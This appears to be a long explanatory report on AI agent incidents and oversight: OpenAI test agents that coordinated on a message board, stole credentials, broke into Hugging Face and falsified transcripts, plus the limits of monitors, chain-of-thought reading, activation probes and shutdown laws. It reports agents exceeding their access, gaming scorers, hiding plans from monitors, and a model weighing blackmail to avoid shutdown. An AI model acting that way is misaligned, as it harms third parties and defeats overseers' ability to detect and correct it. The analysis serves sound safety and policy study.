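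The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make the deception clear. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the readers lied, but they aren't confident that they would have caught any lies.

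The records also had gaps. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lack a small part of the run, and some agents exchanged information elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the store, so the investigators can't rule out that agents changed some messages, though they think it unlikely.

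In roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, always on a small scale. An AI reader had searched for such cases and found 96, but it missed others, including one by the agent that founded the board. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors read a different record.

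### What the transcripts made possible

Despite their faults, the transcripts provided information that no other record could have. As the passage in Schneier's article shows, Hugging Face initially believed that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. The agents' messages and reasoning point to a different motive, since the agents could already calculate the flags and wanted to learn about the scorer. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would have done little to discourage these agents.

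The transcripts also showed that tasks no model had solved triggered most of this behaviour. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in. OpenAI can now look for impossible tasks before it runs a test, or let agents report, without penalty, that a task can't be done.

Hugging Face used its logs to work out which credentials the agents had touched, and could then replace them. It published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, two weeks after locking the agents out. OpenAI used its records to find previously unknown flaws in the package store and report them to the store's developer. Reporting the flaws protects other companies that use the same software.

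*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need to explain an incident: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Logs alone are not enough because the cause may lie in how developers trained the model, the situation it was in, or how it understood its instructions. Public incident reports usually omit much of this material because it is sensitive.

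Wijk and colleagues had the first item on this list but only part of the second. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not include the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The investigators could describe those instructions in general terms, but they could not run the internal model that had done most of the attacking. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so nobody could give it the same task with clearer instructions to see whether it behaved differently. Shutting the model down was a sensible way to contain it, but doing so removed one of the best ways to find out why it had behaved as it did. An isolated copy that investigators could query might serve both purposes, if it were isolated better than the original test was.

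### One real alarm in a hundred

After an incident, investigators at least know which week of logs to read, but someone trying to catch the next incident has to search all of them, and almost all the activity they record is harmless.

Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts a day, of which ten are harmful. An automated reader catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 real alarms and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the reader classifies 99.9% of transcripts correctly.

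The next table shows what happens if the reader improves.

| Harmful transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Catching every harmful transcript barely changes the result. Only a lower rate of false alarms changes it much, and developers who lower that rate usually miss more harmful transcripts, as in the fourth row.

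If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the automated reader in the first row creates about 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people. A large developer can afford to employ them, and doing the job without the automated reader would take more than 20,000 people. But each of the 21 checks about 48 alarms a day and sees a real one roughly every other day. People in this position tend to start dismissing alarms, similar to what happens in approval fatigue. Ten minutes is also very little time to check a transcript of several million tokens.

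When they work matters too. If all 21 people work from nine to five, an alarm at six in the evening goes unread for 15 hours. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

This arithmetic explains why a single misbehaving agent is hard to find, but not why OpenAI missed 1,200 of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If there were 30,000, the same automated reader would have flagged about 1,190 of the agents on the message board and only about 29 others, so nearly every alarm would have been real. Three hours after the first message, and roughly two days before the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers, the board had 53 agents. At that point the reader would have raised about 52 real alarms and 30 false ones.

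The calculation assumes that the reader recognises harm, which depends on how developers define it. When Wijk and colleagues had AI readers search for agents that were interested in tampering with their transcripts, the readers flagged about 20% under a strict definition. They flagged about 50% under earlier, looser definitions, some of which also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer.

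### What developers now monitor and block

Before the incident, OpenAI already used AI models to read the reasoning text of some agents, mainly those that write code for its staff. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and wants to cover every model that can use tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. They are useful only to the extent that the reasoning text reflects what the monitored model is doing.

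OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

Under this last rule, staff must stop a test unless they are convinced that nothing is wrong, so being unsure is now enough reason to stop. The rule might well have led to a different decision on 27 June.

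The rule still allows an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. The agent in the earlier example, which takes 10 irreversible actions a minute, would take 600 in that time, plus any it took before the finding. An hour would have been short enough in the attack on Hugging Face, where nearly eleven and a half hours passed between the first theft of internal credentials and the first command an agent ran on the company's servers.

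OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its search methods, and monitors usually do well on the cases their developers had in mind. OpenAI's report also omits how many harmful runs the monitors miss and how many false alarms they raise, so nobody can fill in the table above for the real system.

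Monitoring of this kind detects an action after it has happened. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, can also have a second model review tool calls that need special permissions before they take effect, and either block a risky call or ask the user. When OpenAI applied this reviewer to recorded runs from the attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the commercial product's instructions and harness. Both results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product.

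None of these protections was active in July. OpenAI had switched some of them off for the tests to measure what its models could do without restrictions. As a result, the agents with the most freedom to attack had less supervision than a customer's coding assistant.

A block that works most of the time is less reliable against a group of agents than against one. Suppose a reviewer stops 99% of dangerous attempts, and 700 agents each make one. On average seven get through, and the chance that none does is about 0.1% (0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). One success is enough if agents can share the method on a message board, as when one agent's way into Hugging Face's servers spread to hundreds of others within hours. But the reviewer would also catch the first attempt 99% of the time, so it could protect Hugging Face quite well if someone stopped the test whenever it blocked an attempt.

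### Is a late log still worth keeping?

Logs can be useful even if nobody reads them in time. Investigators read flight recorders after a crash, and what they learn has made flying safer. People and AI agents may also behave better if they expect someone to read the logs eventually.

The agents in this incident believed a scorer would read their transcripts, which deterred them from simply submitting the flags they had calculated. But instead of going back to solving their tasks honestly, they researched how to alter their transcripts and broke into another company to learn about a check that did not exist. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

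One incident can't show that logs never deter agents. A more cautious model, or one with a task it could solve, might follow the rules because people could read its logs. Logs may also discourage employees from ignoring alerts, and employers from putting too few people on call, because investigators could later find out. We can't measure either effect from this incident.

The case that logs help developers learn from past runs is stronger. OpenAI's review of past runs found causes it can address, such as impossible tasks and rewards for cheating. The company has also tightened its rules for responding to alerts, and it paused some training while it made changes. Other developers can learn from this too, because the reports are public.

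But learning from a log takes more than fixing the fault it reveals. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found out how agents had gained administrator rights and closed that route. They did not take the message board into account, and three days later agents had built another board and found another way out. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it corrected the 400 accounts without finding out why the agent had misread the dates.

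The comparison with flight recorders is also limited because a model in training, unlike an aircraft, learns from its runs whether or not anyone has read the logs. In one run that OpenAI examined afterwards, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, received a reward, and became more likely to cheat in the same way. The internal model that led the attack had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. When that training rewarded agents for using such routes, they kept practising while nobody read the transcripts.

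## Can an AI's inner states be recorded and understood?

The transcripts of the July attack show what the agents wrote and which commands they ran, but not the activations, the numbers the models computed to produce that output. When the wholesaler's agent mistook a renewal date for an end date, the mistake happened in its activations, whether or not it also appeared in the agent's text.

A developer can record activations in full, and there is a cheap way to do it. Working out what they mean is much harder.

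### Four megabytes per token

Many developers keep the dimensions of their models secret, but Meta published those of Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers and represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, which every layer updates. At two bytes per number, saving one list per layer takes

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes per token

or 4.1 terabytes per million tokens. A token of English text is only about four characters long, so the record is roughly a million times the size of the text. If the 1,300 transcripts from the July attack averaged 3 million tokens and came from a model of this size, their activations would fill about 16,000 terabytes.

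This record would still be incomplete, because each layer also computes a longer list of 53,248 numbers per token. Saving those as well would raise the total to about 17.5 megabytes per token.

### Recomputing instead of storing

A model's weights and the text so far determine its activations, so a developer can store the weights and text and recompute the activations when needed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes and have to be stored only once. The text adds about 4 megabytes per million tokens.

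The stored text has to include both the model's inputs and the tokens it wrote. A model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it has just computed, so a fresh run from the same prompt would soon produce different text and different activations. In a replay, the developer feeds the recorded tokens back in, and the model repeats its original computation.

Rerunning an AI's computation does not repeat it exactly, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

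The same request can give slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers process requests from many users together in batches, because the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers had blamed the chance order in which a graphics chip finishes calculations that run at the same time.

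Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The company set the model to always choose the most probable token, so random choice could not cause differences, but it still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

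This made the model slower. A smaller Qwen model answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new calculations, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which was still about 60% longer than usual. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown may shrink.

A replay also processes the text differently from the original run. An agent writes one token at a time and reuses stored numbers for everything before it, while a replay has the whole text from the start and can process it in large pieces. The activations match exactly only if both runs do their additions in the same order. The new calculations ensure this by splitting long sums into pieces of a fixed size. The results can still change with the chip or the software version, so a developer who wants exact replays in five years has to keep at least a few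 of today's machines running.

An approximate replay is probably good enough for many purposes. The recorded tokens keep the model on its original text, and small rounding differences should rarely change which ideas a reader finds in the activations. But an auditor who compares fingerprints needs an exact match, because a rounding difference changes the fingerprint just as forgery would. The auditor could also check whether the model would have written the logged text, given exact replay and a record of the random numbers used to select each token.

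Without that check, replaying a falsified transcript produces activations that the model never had. Replaying an accurate transcript can do the same if the server was still using numbers left over from deleted text, as in the audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite. The replay would recalculate those numbers from the transcript, removing the evidence of the error.

### Does the reasoning text give the real reasons?

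A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations. It is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can learn from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. An agent that writes "I'll mark the failed test as passed" may leave out most of its reasons for doing so, but a monitor will catch the cheating. Reasoning written in a shorthand that only the model understands could be perfectly faithful, but a monitor couldn't learn anything from it.

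*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for reading the text in which a model reasons. Its subtitle calls the chance to do so "new and fragile". Today's models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. Models also have to write down their steps to solve hard problems.

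*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that new rewards in training, or designs that let a model reason without words, could end people's ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. To track this, it proposes having another AI model grade reasoning text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). This is cheap enough that a developer could do it for every new model. But a model can get good grades for a clear and complete argument even if it chose its answer for some other reason.

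A stricter test is to change something that affects the model's answer and see whether a monitor can detect the influence from the model's reasoning. OpenAI runs such tests, along with others in which the monitor has to spot misbehaviour. It scores monitors on both the share of cases they catch and the share of harmless ones they correctly clear, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer, and that monitors that saw the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions.

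OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that this kind of monitoring worked less well on Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model, than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed.

In some tests, Astra's reasoning still did not accurately reflect its behaviour. On one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to say that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as a normal way of organising code. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor would miss the workaround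 either way.

OpenAI and AISI also measured two abilities that could make reasoning text less useful.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

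The instructions were harmless, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. A model that controls its reasoning text this well could presumably also keep a bad intention out of it, although the test doesn't show that it would.

The last row matters because reading a model's written reasoning protects people only where the model needs to write it down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that before developers base a safety argument on reading a model's reasoning, they show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing it down. Half an hour of competition maths is much easier than causing a catastrophe, but the figure has risen more than eightfold from one model to the next. AISI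 warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

A customer often can't read the reasoning at all. AISI used the same interface as customers and received only summaries of Astra's reasoning. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. If the wholesaler's agent ran on such a model, the employee looking for the misread date might find nothing in the log between two tool calls.

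### Why training on the reasoning text makes it less informative

A developer who finds plans to cheat in a model's reasoning text might want to penalise them during training. Suppose the model's honest attempts at a set of hard tasks succeed only 20% of the time, while cheating always passes the automatic check. A pass earns 1 point, and the developer subtracts 1 point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning.

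| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty, cheating silently has no advantage over cheating openly. Afterwards, silent cheating earns more reward than anything else, so training makes it more common. The monitor raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the cheating has stopped. The penalty can still produce an honest model if cheating requires written planning, or if the check improves enough that cheating no longer passes.

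Less direct pressure might have a similar effect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to sound blameless in its answers could also change how it reasons. Rewarding brevity to make a model cheaper to run could remove the sentences a monitor needs.

OpenAI denies that it trained Astra directly against its reasoning text, and attributes the decline to greater intelligence. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on the system card, finds this explanation incomplete. Its author would have expected a model with Astra's general abilities to solve maths problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, far below the 30.9 minutes that AISI measured. The extrapolation is rough, and possible contamination of AISI's test could explain the difference.

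Astra's design is another possible cause. A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI uses only a little looping in Astra and believes the effect on monitoring is minimal. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Both men had put their names to the position paper the year before.

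### How a probe reads activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one particular thing in a model's activations. To build one for "this contract has ended", a developer could record the activations while the model reads 1,000 contracts that have ended and 1,000 that are still running. In the simplest kind of probe, training then chooses weights w and a constant b for the formula

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

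where the h's are the activations. The score should be positive for contracts that have ended and negative for the others.

Suppose each activation list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for ended contracts and (1, 1) for running ones. The averages differ only in the first number, h₁, so a suitable probe is score = 2h₁ − 4. A new contract that produces (2.8, 5) scores 1.6, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as ended.

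For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, such a probe needs 16,384 multiplications per token, while the model itself does about 405 billion. A developer could easily run hundreds of probes on all of the model's input and output.

Running a probe on every token also multiplies its errors. A probe that wrongly fires on one token in 100,000 raises about 30 false alarms in a transcript of 3 million tokens. To reduce false alarms, the developer can average the scores over longer passages, or use the probe to choose which passages a slower, more careful monitor should read. However, averaging can hide a brief signal.

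The training examples are a bigger problem. Genuine misconduct is rare, so a developer training a probe to detect deception usually has to stage examples, for instance by telling the model to lie. The probe may then learn to recognise instructions to lie, and miss a model that deceives without being told to.

Sincere mistakes are another problem, because a probe can't reveal them on its own. If the wholesaler's agent misreads a renewal date and concludes that a current contract has ended, the probe should report "ended" too, since it tracks what the agent concluded. It helps only if another source, such as the second program that checks dates, supplies the correct answer.

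### Words the model has not written

A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to read a wider range of a model's unspoken ideas without choosing in advance which ones to look for, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude models.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks of each word in the model's vocabulary how strongly the current activations dispose the model to say it, now or later. The researchers change an activation very slightly and calculate the effect on the model's final layer. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Then

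word scores = W × J × activation

where W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into scores for words. (The full method also rescales the numbers.) The highest-scoring words form a short list that a person can read. Averaging over many texts is what separates a general readiness to say "spider" from the effect the same activation has in one sentence.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the text nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's output. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the "ant" part, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps changed the answer to the matching one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the models use the information the lens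 shows. A swap is a stricter test than a probe's correct classification, because a probe can pick up information that is in the activations but plays no part in the answer.

In safety tests, the lens also showed things that the models' output did not. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another test, it failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception.

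Another test gave Sonnet 4.5 access to the emails of an executive who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model began its reply, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the parts of the activations that represented being in a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So some of its good behaviour came from recognising the test, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs.

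### The part that stays unread

About 25 of the lens's words are typically active above chance level at any moment. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, a measure of how much the numbers vary. In an experiment that divided the representation of a concept in two, the readable part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The readable part therefore matters far more for what the model can report than its share of the variance suggests, but nobody can convert these figures into a share of the model's computation.

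Gurnee and colleagues tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do without its most active words by suppressing them. The model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about spiders fell to almost zero under the strongest suppression. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

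In a test with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the model was doing. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said the passage was in French if asked which language it was in, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The swap did not reach the information that kept it writing in Spanish. In a similar test, the model broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers appeared when someone asked how long the line was.

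Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic, and say the lens might also miss well-practised misbehaviour. The lens also produces few interpretable results in the first third of the layers, and it reads one token at a time, so it can miss an idea that takes several tokens to name.

In the wholesaler's case, the lens might show "expired" as the agent reads a renewal date. If the agent automatically treats such dates as end dates, the lens might show nothing unusual. It wouldn't show "fake" or "hiding" in either case, because the agent isn't hiding anything.

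### Does partial reading catch enough?

Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, agrees that Astra's declining monitorability is worrying, but says that monitors which see both reasoning and actions still work reliably. This is a reasonable defence of the monitoring OpenAI uses. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks that needed little written reasoning. Misconduct also usually has to end in an action, which these monitors can see. The agents in July wrote about their plans so openly that even a mediocre reader would have found them.

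OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol, but concludes that developers need ways to examine a model other than reading its chain of thought. The company is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour partly depends on monitoring, which the company itself reports has declined. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes this point about several of OpenAI's tests, and a sequel, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, finds OpenAI too confident about what Astra cannot hide. The first essay compares written reasoning to a conspirator's notebook that the police can read. The conspirator can still use it for train times and prices, as long as he leaves out the plot. A model could likewise write down the innocent parts of a harmful task and keep the rest unwritten.

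In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90% of the cases, Sol would receive 90 flags. Astra's 45 flags could then come from 50 cases caught at the same rate, or from 100 cases caught at a rate of 45%. The second explanation seems less likely for misconduct that shows in a model's actions, because monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra, so missed cases could still explain some of the difference.

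Developers can test a monitor by planting known cases of misconduct and counting how many it finds. This measures the monitor's error rate for the kinds of misconduct they thought to plant, but not for unfamiliar kinds.

Comparing the results of two different detection methods can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose a monitor of reasoning text finds 40 genuine cases and a probe finds 30, with 20 found by both. The probe caught half of the monitor's cases. If it also catches half of all cases, there are 60 in total. The two methods found 50 between them, so they missed about 10.

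The estimate assumes that the two readers' misses are independent. This is probably false for text monitors and the Jacobian lens, because a misbehaviour that training has made automatic may occur without either written reasoning or the representations that the lens can read. Both would then miss the same cases, and the estimate would be too low.

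## What do laws on shutdown and logging require, and who decides?

A developer can keep good logs and a working off-switch and still decide not to use them. Some lawmakers therefore want governments to be able to order a shutdown. The US government ordered one in June 2026 under an export control law.

### Eighteen days without two models

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so within hours it closed both models to everyone. Its older models stayed available.

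The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks says that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the technique mostly involved asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

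According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return the next day. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side described any technical changes that led to the reversal. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the 18 days of controls achieved.

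Some of the harm from the shutdown order is visible. Anthropic had been offering the model to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, saying that losing access was making its business less viable. CEPA, a think tank, says the shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems against attack, because they lost the same tools.

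In June the off-switch worked almost perfectly because both models ran on servers where Anthropic could refuse requests, but nobody had established a good reason to use it. A month later, OpenAI left its own agents running despite having plenty of evidence against them.

### An export law for something that stays at home

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately inform a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it applied to every foreign national.

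It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who receives a model's weights clearly has the technology, but someone who types a question receives only text, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to call a release, because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

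Commerce could respond that a model's answers are a controlled release because a rival can copy the model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. That argument seems weak, because the same rules exempt compiled programs, the form of software that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the original code from them. Rozenshtein suggests instead that an individual answer counts as technology when it contains information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. He considers the government's legal authority plausible but unsettled.

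He mainly criticises the decision itself, calling it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The government had set no threshold for how dangerous a jailbreak must be, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The company and its critics in government therefore agree that officials should have some power to block models, but disagree about what officials should have to show before using it.

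### The EU's stop button

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have logs and a way to stop them. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
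| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting it too much, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give competent people the authority to oversee it, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

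The phrase "in a safe state" in Article 14 covers cases like the self-driving car on the motorway, which mustn't simply switch off. Article 26 addresses part of the fifth condition listed at the start, that those who hold the switch use it, by requiring deployers to suspend the system once they have reason to think there is such a risk. Under both articles, the decision to stop begins with the company that uses the system.

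Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping logs. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover that its agents had got into the Medicare portal. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and records kept for only that long would have been deleted before OpenAI's discovery. But under all four articles, a provider can meet the logging duty with a log that only its own software writes.

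The wholesaler would probably have none of these duties, because closing customer accounts is not on the list of high-risk uses. The same agent would come under the Act if the company used it to sort job applications. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Zhao sets out.

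### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would replace improvised orders with a defined power. It would cover AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions each year.

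Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users, and shut the model down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

1. The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
2. It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
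3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. People lose control of it, meaning that it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If DHS determines that such an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The response might be suspending one account or shutting down the whole model. The company must then preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and DHS must verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If DHS doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

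Violations would bring fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, could defy an order and still earn more from the model than it pays in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to comply, which is a stronger threat to a large company.

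On 26 November the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, who had just won a leadership post among House Democrats, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Would it have covered the July attack?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the break-in at Hugging Face and the June shutdown, but the bill as drafted would probably have applied to neither. The text Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the drafters presumably did not have the break-in in mind.

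The main obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

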